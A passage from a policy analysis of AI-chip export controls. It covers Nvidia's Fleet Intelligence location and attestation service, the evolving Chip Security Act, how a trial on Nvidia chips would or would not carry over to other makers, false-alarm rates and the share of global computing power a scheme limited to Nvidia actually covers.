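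### From an opt-in tool to Fleet Intelligence

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia had demonstrated it privately in the preceding months, according to The Standard's version of the story, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Customers would install it as an optional update. It would combine measurements of time delay with the chips' confidential-computing functions, which also produce signed attestation reports. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips, according to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*.

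Nvidia's own announcement that month hardly mentioned location. It described an opt-in service that customers would install themselves to monitor power use, heat, errors and software settings across a large group of chips. The software would only read data and could not change a chip's settings. Nvidia also repeated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could locate a chip, but MIT Technology Review later wrote that Nvidia had confirmed to Reuters that it could indicate the country.

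The service became generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid dates Nvidia's technical description to 11 May, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) covered the release two days later. It is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data-centre chips. According to Nvidia, it works like this:

1. The customer installs a small program, called the agent, on each server that contains GPUs. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so customers can see what it collects.
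2. The agent streams readings about the server, its chips and its network to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.
3. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent obtains measurements of each chip's firmware and settings, which the chip signs with a key that traces back to Nvidia.
4. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.
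5. The customer sees the results on a dashboard and can download them as a report.

The signed check in steps 3 and 4 is remote attestation, and it works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For Hopper chips such as the H100, the service has only the agent's readings. The agent runs on a server that the owner controls, and its code is public, so a dishonest owner could presumably run an altered copy that reports false readings. Nvidia is also checking its own chips. It makes the key, writes the reference values and runs the service that issues the result, so an outside auditor who receives a pass has to trust Nvidia for all three.

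Attestation cannot show where a chip is, so the location has to come from another source. According to Nvidia's May description, the service groups servers into "compute zones" by the physical or cloud location in which the customer enrolled them. The description includes no method of timing signals, so a zone may be only a label that the customer chose. EconoTimes reported after the November announcement that the service does use communication delays, as the Reuters story had said it would. If so, Nvidia has either added the function since May or chosen not to describe it. Delay measurements would give an auditor better evidence than the owner's own label, because the owner cannot shorten a delay.

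Early customers had a reason to install Fleet Intelligence that was unrelated to smuggling. The chief scientist of Lambda, an American cloud company that tested it before release, praised its warnings about failing chips. Operators will accept some monitoring to keep expensive machines running, but smugglers will not install the agent. Because it was opt-in, Fleet Intelligence was the weakest kind of Nvidia-first scheme, in which Nvidia acts alone and customers can decline.

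### How the bill changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, the bill's House sponsor, offered a much longer version as an amendment to a larger House bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), keeps the original's aim but reorders the steps and allows more ways to comply.

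| | As introduced, May 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Commerce requires location verification within 180 days | Commerce assesses possible mechanisms and reports to Congress within 210 days |
| Rule-making | Within the same 180 days | Proposed rule within 270 days, final rule within one year |
| What a mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Show reliably whether someone has diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
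| Chips | 3A090, 4A090 and closely related categories | A similar list, limited to products designed or marketed for data centres |
| Reports of diversion | Licence holders must make them | Commerce may require them when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be |
| Later mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | None | Available if Commerce makes several findings and notifies Congress |

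The opening assessment gives the trade bodies much of the feasibility review they requested in July 2025. They wanted it before Congress legislated, but the amendment puts it afterward and sets a deadline, so the review should not be able to postpone the rule. It could still weaken the rule a good deal, because Commerce has to impose the requirement only as far as is consistent with its own recommendations. If officials concluded that pings were unreliable, they could recommend something milder.

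The text includes milder options. A mechanism can be a ping-based check through a trusted landmark, a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's site, or any other method that gives Commerce "significant confidence". Commerce can also accept a company's periodic statement that all its chips are accounted for. The amendment calls these statements "attestations", which is confusing because they don't involve signatures produced by the chips. A company headquartered in the United States qualifies if it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

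That last option suits Google, Amazon and Microsoft far better than Nvidia and AMD. The first three mostly run their own chips themselves, so they could probably comply by making regular statements, without adding any new function to a TPU, Trainium or Maia. Nvidia and AMD have many foreign customers, so they would have to rely more on audits or pings. The law would thus cover every designer that exports from the United States, but governance features in the hardware or firmware might appear only on the chips that designers sell, not across the industry.

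Commerce could also treat companies differently, because the amendment lets it require mechanisms that vary "by geographical region and by party", according to the risk of diversion. The text does not define "party", but the word could plausibly cover designers as well as exporters and buyers. If so, Commerce could require pings from Nvidia's chips in the first year and accept inventories from AMD, on the ground that smugglers prefer Nvidia's chips. AMD would still have a legal duty from the start, so this would be a phased vendor-neutral rule rather than a first step that binds only Nvidia. Still, it is the easiest legal way to start with Nvidia under any of these texts, since Congress would not have to name the company and BIS would not need a private letter.

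The amendment also drops the studies of ways to check a chip's computations or alter a smuggled chip, and it places no duty on a manufacturer such as TSMC unless that company also designs the chip. It specifies that the act does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofences or physical changes to hardware, or to regulate chips inside the United States. These clauses do not forbid such measures, and the same passage preserves the department's other powers, but a government that wanted an off-switch would have to rely on some other authority.

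The waiver deals with competition from chips that the law does not cover, such as those Huawei makes and sells in China. Commerce could suspend the requirements only if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with the supply of foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days beforehand. Companies would have less room to challenge the final rule in court, because the amendment extends to the act the same exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act that already protects BIS's decisions from most lawsuits. Commerce would still have to consult the public while writing the rule.

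Later descriptions of the bill match the June amendment. In November, MIT Technology Review described a draft that allowed facility inspections, company attestations or pings. Eastland reported in December that the act would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which also allows alternatives to location tracking.

### Whether chip makers can do it

The SIA was still opposing the bill in March 2026, and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could implement the measures, which is hard to reconcile with the SIA's position. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the interview, quotes him as recalling their reaction as "yeah, of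 course we can do this". Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

So the evidence is one legislator's memory of private conversations about a bill that he wants to pass. He is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, so he is better placed than most to follow such conversations. In an earlier interview he said that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its chips, and independent experts agreed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill*. Nvidia's demonstration of location software to outsiders in 2025, some months before the SIA described such mandates as untested, also supports him.

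The SIA and Foster may both be roughly right. The SIA was writing about a duty on the whole industry, while Foster was talking only about Nvidia, which already had signed attestation reports to build on. Feasibility also depends on how secure the report must be. It is fairly easy to make an honest owner's chip report a rough location, but much harder to make that report hold up against a smuggler who has extracted the chip's secret key. Nothing in Foster's account suggests that Nvidia promised him that level of security.

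The SIA raises a serious objection to the original bill, which required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days, but the objection is weak against the June amendment, which would let a company comply through site visits that Nvidia already makes.

### The measures of 30 November 2026

Nvidia changed its policy during a smuggling inquiry into Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and major Nvidia customer accused of helping supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which names organisations that exporters generally need a licence to supply. Huang was due to face three House committees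 in private on 1 December and the Senate Banking Committee in public on 3 December, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*.

Nvidia announced its measures on 30 November, the day before the first of these sessions. Neoclouds outside the US would have to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records feed audits by BIS. The company also promised to apply the government's new remote-access rules worldwide, and created three senior posts, including a chief compliance officer who will report to both Huang and the board. Bloomberg, which Stanciuc cites, judged the measures a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

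Customers use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS asks, and no report describes the agency receiving data from the chips directly. An auditor would see a record produced by Nvidia's service, partly from software running on the customer's own servers. The record could still help BIS considerably, because its inspectors seldom visit in person and it can request the record from Washington. Comparing the chips on the dashboard with the chips the neocloud bought would catch a smuggler, and Nvidia should know roughly how many it has supplied.

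Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery. Martin's CBS News article, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, lists these visits with the new safeguards but quotes the announcement as saying that Nvidia will "continue" them. The visits were therefore already in place while the chips in the Megaspeed case were allegedly disappearing. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having falsely claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, some of which had reportedly turned up in Shanghai, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Her accusation is not a finding. A site visit only establishes which chips were in the building that day, so a daily electronic check would considerably shorten the time that chips go unchecked.

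Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during an audit, TecnoAndroid notes. The requirement covers only neoclouds, which leaves out universities, server distributors and companies with obscure owners that buy machines for themselves. These are the buyers that Kondi's customs records pointed to. A neocloud whose chips are all Hoppers could also install Fleet Intelligence as instructed without any of its chips signing a report.

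Nvidia said more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs were already on Fleet Intelligence. That is about as many as a frontier developer may use to train one system, and a small part of what Nvidia has sold. The count predates the new requirement, so it covers only GPUs whose owners chose the service. Nvidia did not break it down by generation, so some of the chips may be unable to attest to their identity, and the reports do not include the number outside the United States.

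All of these measures belong to the version in which Nvidia acts alone. There is no public sign that Nvidia has struck a bargain with the administration or that BIS has made Fleet Intelligence a condition of any licence. BIS could add such a condition without a new law. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would gladly promise to use the tool if that helped customers get approval for GPUs. If BIS gave weight to such promises in its licensing decisions, a company policy would become close to a government requirement, but only for Nvidia's chips. AMD's customers could not make a similar promise unless AMD built an equivalent tool.

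The change also shows that calling the tool optional did little to guarantee it would stay optional. Customers who installed it for maintenance in the spring of 2026, believing they could remove it, may now have to keep it and may have to show its records to a US agency.

### The defence bill

Supporters of the Chip Security Act chose to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators then had to agree on a single text. Lau and colleagues report that members circulated revised wording for several chip bills in November, and that the leaders of both parties in the House supported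 adding chip restrictions.

Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee and the last person who had to agree, backed the measures on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signalled support for them. At the hearing he asked whether companies could hold America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", which is in effect an argument for a statute rather than a company policy. Nvidia afterwards pointed to Fleet Intelligence as a "new piece of technology", although it had announced the software a year earlier.

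Scott also cleared the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, and the Match Act, which concerns chip-making equipment, at the same time. Eastland's sources said that all three bills had changed little in the negotiations. As of 4 December the negotiators had not released the final defence bill, and neither chamber had voted on it. The White House often seeks changes at this stage. Any of the three could still be removed late, as the Gain AI Act was in 2025, but that is less likely now that the leaders of both chambers have agreed to include them.

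If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026 and it kept the deadlines in the June amendment, Commerce's report to Congress would be due in late July 2027, a proposed rule in late September and the final rule at the end of the year. The first review of stronger mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028, and Commerce would then have up to two years to require any of them. Nvidia's own requirement could therefore be in force for a year or more before any other chip designer had to do anything.

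Foster told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a stricter bill, under which anyone operating an advanced GPU would need a licence. He had earlier described to Reuters a plan to stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper export licence, the kind of enforcement feature that Nvidia has opposed most firmly. His party, the Democrats, will control the House and the Senate from January 2027.

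## What a trial on Nvidia's chips would prove about other makers' chips

Nvidia's tracking requirement may give location checks their first large test, well before the Chip Security Act could bind any other designer. Anyone who wants to start with Nvidia could count that as a benefit, because a working system is more persuasive than a feasibility study. The argument has three premises:

1. Location checks work on Nvidia's chips, and a trial can show it.
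2. Checks that work on Nvidia's chips will work on other makers' chips.
3. A successful trial will remove the objection that blocks a rule for every maker.

The evidence supports the claim about Nvidia's chips, at least where the owner is honest. The claim about other makers is true of some parts of the system but not of those each maker builds for itself. The claim about objections is the weakest, because Nvidia and its trade association kept resisting a general rule after Nvidia had shown it could locate its own chips.

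### How well the checks work on Nvidia's chips

Engineers have already estimated the location of Nvidia H100 chips by timing their replies to servers at known places. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call this a successful but rudimentary prototype. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, cites a demonstration on H100s and says the method can achieve "country-level precision" without new hardware. Neither source gives the number of chips, their distance from the servers or how often the location estimate was wrong. The H100 work therefore shows that the method can run on an existing chip, but not how reliable it would be across thousands of them. Country-level precision also depends on how close together the countries are.

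Nvidia's own version is more developed but covers fewer chips. When Nvidia privately demonstrated its location software in 2025, it was exploring ways to support Hopper and the older Ampere generation, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The released service still offers attestation only on later generations, which leaves out the H100, the chip others used for the prototype. So a demonstration on one Nvidia chip does not guarantee a working feature even on Nvidia's other chips.

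Estimates of how long a full system would take differ. Avellar and Grunewald include ping-based checks among the methods that BIS could put in place in about a year, and rate them as highly effective. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates their feasibility as high but allows two to four years. The gap may reflect the works' different purposes, since a check that gives investigators useful leads on smugglers can be much cruder than one that governments would rely on to hold each other to a treaty. None of this evidence shows that the checks would withstand a well-funded attacker, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the H100's protections are probably too weak, so new chips could be needed.

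The cost looks low. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia, because its chips already have the communication hardware they need. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They attribute both figures to the 2024 IAPS report, but that report's summary put the whole system at less than $1 million over several years. The higher figures are safer to plan with. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 400 chips at roughly $30,000 each.

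CSET compared costs differently, by estimating how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors, told Tavenner that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. A result that holds across so many combinations of assumptions is unlikely to depend on any one of them. But the detection numbers are the model's estimates, and nobody has yet measured the real ones. The comparison also doesn't show whether either method is worth its cost. A trial on Nvidia's chips could replace some of the model's assumptions with measurements.

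### Which parts would carry over

Much of a location-check system does not depend on who designed the chip.

| Part | Would Nvidia's version serve another maker? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark servers | Yes, once they hold the other maker's certificates | A server sends a number, times the reply and checks a signature |
| Delay analysis | Almost entirely | Signals travel through fibre at the same speed whoever made the chip |
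| Chip registry | Yes | It lists each chip's identifier, buyer and approved site |
| Reporting rules | Yes | They apply to companies, not to hardware |
| Secret keys | No | Each maker puts its own keys into its own chips |
| Firmware | No | A chip accepts only firmware that its maker has signed |
| Attestation service | No | It compares a chip's report with the maker's own reference values |

The delay analysis could be the most valuable result of Nvidia's trial. Over a year, the operators would learn which internet routes are slow, how much travel times vary from day to day, and where they need more servers. All of this would apply to an AMD chip in the same building. They would have to remeasure only the time the chip takes to sign its reply. If AMD's chip took 1 ms longer than Nvidia's, the extra delay would add 100 km to the estimated distance unless the analysts subtracted it.

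The servers and the registry carry over only if other makers can use them. Avellar and Grunewald assign the landmark servers to the chip makers, so AMD might learn from Nvidia's network but still have to build its own. Five separate networks would cost $12.5 million to $62.5 million a year in total, against $2.5 million to $12.5 million for one shared network. Even $62.5 million a year is only about the price of 2,000 chips, so duplication would be wasteful but not prohibitive. Sharing a registry is harder, because it would contain each maker's customer list and AMD is unlikely to hand its list to Nvidia. Avellar and Grunewald avoid this problem by proposing that BIS hold the registry.

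Each maker has to supply the remaining parts, which make a chip's reply trustworthy. It must give every chip a unique secret key, store the key securely, and write the software that answers the servers. Nvidia had done most of this for commercial reasons before anyone proposed location checks. An estimate of under $1 million for the update therefore fits Nvidia better than a maker that would have to add keys first and might have to wait for its next generation of chips to do so. Small makers would also find the cost harder to absorb, because a $1 million firmware update would cost $1 per chip for a company that exports a million chips and $1,000 per chip for one that exports a thousand.

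Other makers may not want the same method. Semiconductor Engineering reports that no single approach works best everywhere, because the precision needed and the acceptable cost vary by type of chip and system. It describes an alternative in which neighbouring systems keep checking that the others are still there. This shows that the systems are together but not where they are. That might suit a company that runs thousands of its own chips side by side, but a trial of Nvidia's pings would reveal little about this method.

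### Attestation on AMD's chips and on companies' own chips

Nvidia's attestation works on chips that other companies own and run. Regulators need this for export enforcement, because the customer is the party under suspicion.

AMD is in a similar position because it also sells chips to others. Its server processors have supported attestation for years, and when it launched its MI350 series of AI chips in 2025, it listed attestation among their security features. This would make the MI350 a natural candidate for a second trial. Success on a Blackwell chip would show AMD's engineers that such a system is possible, but AMD would still have to supply its own certificates, signed firmware and reference values, and add software that answers timed messages.

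Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built security functions mainly to reassure people who use their clouds:

- Google launched a service called Private AI Compute in 2025 that runs on its TPUs. A user's device relies on remote attestation to confirm that it has reached the protected system before sending it data.
- Amazon builds its Trainium servers around a security system called Nitro, which can attest to the software that a customer's rented server is running.
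- Microsoft has said that the network connecting its Maia chips supports encryption, which protects data in transit but does not identify a chip to an outsider.

A trial on Nvidia's chips would be good evidence about AMD's chips but rather poor evidence about Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's. Each of those three companies usually designs its chips, owns them, runs the data centres and holds the keys. Its attestation can reassure a customer that nobody has altered the software, but a regulator who asked where Google's TPUs were would have to rely on Google's own answer, signed with Google's keys. The likely offences also differ. Nvidia and BIS worry about buyers reselling chips, while Google is much less likely to lose track of TPUs in its own buildings than to rent them to the wrong customer, which a location ping cannot detect.

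### Recognising a chip without its maker's keys

If keys are the part that does not carry over to other makers' chips, a method that works without them could make an industry-wide system much easier. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying a chip by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between any two GPUs. Their program makes many parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. That order varies slightly from chip to chip, so it acts as a fingerprint.

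To stop an owner from replaying an old answer, Tee and Happel start each race from a number called a seed. The seed sets which parts race and how long each one waits, so a different seed gives a different fingerprint. Before a chip goes on sale, the system's operator would record its answers to many seeds. Later, a server would send the chip one unused seed, compare the answer with the record and time the reply.

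In a small experiment, Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s through an online marketplace and ran the program 10 times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They treated eight of every ten runs as the stored record and used the other two as tests. A single test run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two test runs, they identified the right chip every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. A further test on eight chips and 16 seeds confirmed that different seeds give clearly different fingerprints.

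These are good results for a first attempt, but the interval allows for an error rate that would be a serious problem at scale. If the true accuracy were 98.5%, a round of checks on 100,000 chips would misidentify 1,500 of them. Tee and Happel say they would need to test more chips and seeds, and check whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, changes in temperature and years of use. They also say nobody has yet established how secure the method is.

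Timing may be the harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the replies in a ping-based check take a few thousandths of a second. If the running time varied by 1%, or 29 ms, the uncertainty in the distance would be 2,900 km, more than the distance from Tokyo to Shanghai. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time has to be consistent but do not report how consistent it was.

The method has so far been tested only on Nvidia chips, and its program was developed by trial and error because Nvidia keeps the details of its GPUs secret. Someone would have to repeat that work for AMD's chips and again for Google's. Outsiders could do this without the maker's secret keys, but only if they could record each chip's fingerprints before it was sold. A maker that was slow to build attestation would then have a weaker excuse for not taking part.

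*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) similarly combines a physical fingerprint with a distance limit, for rented GPUs that do not offer attestation to the customer. The paper says that the guarantees are weaker than a cryptographic key's and that the owner can refuse to run the test. The method would suit a cloud company that wanted to prove it was complying, but not a search for smuggled chips.

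### Whether a demonstration would end the objections

The claim that a demonstration will remove the main objection has already been partly tested. AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that Nvidia had recently acknowledged that a system to transmit limited data, including location, was technically feasible. Nvidia demonstrated such software later that year. Yet in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association still described the bill's mandates as potentially infeasible. Transformer noted that Nvidia had resisted endorsing the bill while saying that its GPUs could already gather the necessary data.

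The association speaks for many companies, so its objection can still hold however many demonstrations Nvidia gives. Only a second maker's success would weaken it much.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, Nvidia's fallback argument, which does not depend on feasibility, is that location checks are not foolproof. The foundation, a think tank that supports the bill, accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. But it argues that they would still deter smuggling, particularly to large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is a reasonable answer for large buyers, but less convincing for a company that smuggles a few servers at a time.

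Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that tracking was not viable and risked doing more harm than good, with false alarms and compliance costs falling on companies that obey the rules. A trial could settle much of this, possibly in Hoefer's favour, by measuring how often the checks wrongly flag an honest owner.

A successful trial could strengthen one objection, because it would make it clearer to foreign buyers that an American company can tell roughly where their chips are. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies, according to TRT World. The bill requires no kill switch or geofence, but that may not matter to a foreign buyer.

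Demonstrations probably have some influence on Congress. Representative Foster's case for the bill relies partly on what Nvidia has already built, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously three months after the news of Nvidia's software. But Congress also learned about large smuggling cases in the same period, and those may have mattered more.

A failure would be more informative than a success. Nvidia has keys in its chips, an attestation service, plenty of money and more than 100,000 GPUs already on its monitoring system, so it is close to the easiest case. If pings proved unreliable on Nvidia's chips, Congress would have a strong reason not to demand them from everyone else. Success would show only that pings work for the company best prepared to provide them. Even a failure would need independent confirmation, because Nvidia would be running the test and has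 opposed the bill that depends on the result.

### How false alarms depend on the number of diverted chips

Errors too rare to notice in a small demonstration can still overwhelm a large system. Suppose owners have enrolled 100,000 chips, roughly the number Nvidia reports on Fleet Intelligence. Suppose also that each check wrongly flags 0.1% of the chips that are in the right place and correctly flags 80% of those that are not. The chance that an alarm is correct then depends almost entirely on how many chips smugglers have diverted.

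| Diverted chips among 100,000 | True alarms per check | False alarms per check | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | about 100 | 7% |
| 500 | 400 | about 100 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 800 | about 100 | 89% |

The system is the same in every row. With 10 diverted chips, an investigator who followed up every alarm would waste more than nine trips in ten. With 1,000, almost every trip would be worthwhile. A demonstration on 100 chips at the same error rate would produce one false alarm for every ten times the whole set was checked, so it could easily look perfect.

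Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent". It is unclear what this is a percentage of, but if it applied to the enrolled chips, fewer than 500 of them would be diverted. Court cases also include only the smuggling that prosecutors have found. Feldgoise told Tavenner that it matters a lot whether 50% or 90% of smuggling remains hidden. The true total would be twice the detected amount if 50% were hidden and ten times if 90% were. To account for hidden smuggling, Epoch AI, a research group, runs simulations based on indictments and press investigations.

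The enrolled chips are also not a random sample, because smugglers will avoid a voluntary service. A voluntary trial may therefore contain hardly any diverted chips, and most of its alarms will be false. Making the service compulsory should raise the share of true alarms even if the software does not change. Officials could misread a voluntary trial by concluding that smuggling is rare or that the checks are useless.

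At 100 false alarms a day among 100,000 chips, BIS would receive 36,500 a year. If each took an hour to resolve, they would occupy about 18 people full time. Investigating only chips that fail two checks in a row would reduce this work, but by less than if false alarms were random. In that case, the number would fall from 100 to 0.1 per pair of checks, while the share of diverted chips detected would fall from 80% to 64%. IAPS points out that a data centre that changes its internet connection can look like one that has moved, and its chips would then fail the next day's check too.

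Failures with a common cause should be quicker to resolve than unrelated ones. If 100 chips in one building fail on the same morning, one phone call may explain them all. The number of buildings with an alarm might therefore predict the workload better than the number of failed chips, and a trial should report both.

An alarm can remain ambiguous even after an investigation. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips behind internet addresses that appeared to be in China, according to The Vanguard USA. Lava warned that the traffic might only have passed through China and that the finding did not establish a violation. Someone has to visit to find out, and AI Frontiers describes BIS as badly underfunded. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald say even this would not close the funding gap.

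A false-alarm rate measured on Nvidia's chips would only partly predict the rate on AMD's. False alarms caused by internet problems would be about as common for both. Those caused by the chip, such as when a firmware fault stops it from replying, would depend on each maker's software.

### What a proper trial would need

Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds is the nearest thing to a live trial. Unlike the earlier demonstrations, it could let Nvidia's staff use site visits to check which alarms were right. But Nvidia has announced no plan to publish the results, and it aims to comply with export rules rather than to answer a research question. A trial that could inform a rule for every maker would need four more things.

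A trial on Nvidia's chips needs a specific question and a passing mark, both set in advance. For example, can the system detect within a day that a chip has left Malaysia, while wrongly flagging fewer than one in 1,000 of the chips that stayed? Otherwise, Nvidia could count any outcome as a success, even if all it showed was that customers had installed the software.

The trial also needs chips from a second vendor. Testing only Nvidia's chips, however many, cannot directly show whether the system works on other makers' chips. Testers could put AMD's chips in the same buildings and on the same network as Nvidia's, so that any difference in the results would come from the chips rather than the buildings or network.

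The testers should be independent of the makers and know where every test chip is. They could move some chips to other countries, with permission from BIS, without telling the people who run the checks. Ordinary customers' chips would be a poor test of detection because nobody knows which of them are missing.

The testers should publish the failures, including the chips that never replied and the owners who dropped out. Excluding these would overstate the system's reliability.

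Such a trial would need a few thousand chips from each maker, far more than the 24 in the fingerprinting experiment but a small fraction of the number Nvidia's foreign customers already own. If testers ran 3,000 independent checks on chips in the right place and saw no false alarms, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate of false alarms was below 0.1%. Checks on the same chip on successive days are not independent, so testers should spread the 3,000 across many chips and sites. If they moved 100 chips and the system caught 80, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 72% and 88%. They would need to repeat both tests at the same size on AMD's chips.

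CSET recommends that regulators gather evidence differently, by starting with a flexible rule that lets each responsible company choose its own method of location verification. The industry could then develop, test and evaluate solutions. Afterward, BIS could require the methods it found most suitable or keep the rule flexible. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a company's method should have to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable from the start. Of the methods CSET assessed, including video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory tools, only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria.

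This plan has a clear advantage over starting with Nvidia because AMD and the other makers would take part from the beginning. BIS would learn during the testing period which companies have trouble, instead of guessing from Nvidia's experience. Like any phased vendor-neutral rule, the plan would also bind every company throughout.

If each company chooses its own method, the evidence might not be comparable. AMD could choose physical inspections and Nvidia pings, and after two years BIS would still not know whether pings work on AMD's chips. Companies that test their own methods also have an incentive to report good results. BIS could reduce both problems by paying for a small independent trial of pings on several makers' chips during the testing period, and by making every company report how many chips it checked, how many alarms it had, and what it found when it followed them up.

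## How much a scheme limited to Nvidia covers, and how that gets overstated

A trial can show how well location checks work on the chips that take part, but not how much of the world's AI computing power a scheme covers. Nvidia makes about two-thirds of that power, so a scheme limited to Nvidia can sound as though it covers most of it. But the chips enrolled in Nvidia's monitoring service in late 2026 probably accounted for less than 1% of the world total. Starting small does no harm in itself, but officials who overestimate the scheme's coverage may drop other checks.

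### How to calculate coverage

Nominal coverage is the share of AI computing power made by the companies a scheme names. Effective coverage is the share on which the governance feature is present, switched on and able to reveal a breach. False coverage is the gap between the coverage decision-makers believe they have and the effective coverage. Even a tiny scheme has no false coverage if decision-makers know how little it covers.

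Effective coverage depends on four numbers for each maker:

- the maker's share of AI computing power;
- the fraction of its chips that have the feature;
- the fraction of those chips that their owners have enrolled;
- the chance that a breach involving an enrolled chip would show.

Multiplying the four gives one maker's contribution, and adding up the makers gives the total:

effective coverage = sum over all makers of (share × fraction with feature × fraction enrolled × chance of detection)

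The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Scheme | Calculation | Effective coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 10% enrolled | 60% × 70% × 10% × 80% | 3.4% |
| Nvidia, 50% enrolled | 60% × 70% × 50% × 80% | 16.8% |
| Nvidia, 10% enrolled, plus a second maker with a 10% share, fully enrolled | 3.4% + (10% × 100% × 100% × 80%) | 11.4% |
| Nvidia, fully enrolled | 60% × 70% × 100% × 80% | 33.6% |

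Nominal coverage in the first row is 60%, so an official who relied on that figure would overestimate real coverage by about 57 points. Raising Nvidia's enrolment from 10% to 50% adds 13 points of coverage. Bringing in the second maker instead adds 8, even generously assuming that all of its chips have the feature. Each extra percentage point of enrolment among Nvidia's chips adds about a third of a point of coverage, so raising Nvidia's enrolment to 34% would add as much as bringing in the second maker.

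Enrolling more Nvidia chips adds more coverage than bringing in another maker, as long as most of Nvidia's capable chips are unenrolled and the next maker is small. Once every capable Nvidia chip is enrolled, coverage can rise only if owners replace their older chips, engineers improve the checks or another maker joins. Even a perfect scheme limited to Nvidia could not cover more than Nvidia's share.

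### How computing power divides among the makers

Adding up different makers' chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, calculated by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Voronoi's *Ranked* uses the same measure for shipments in the last quarter of 2025.

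| Maker | H100-equivalents shipped, fourth quarter of 2025 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
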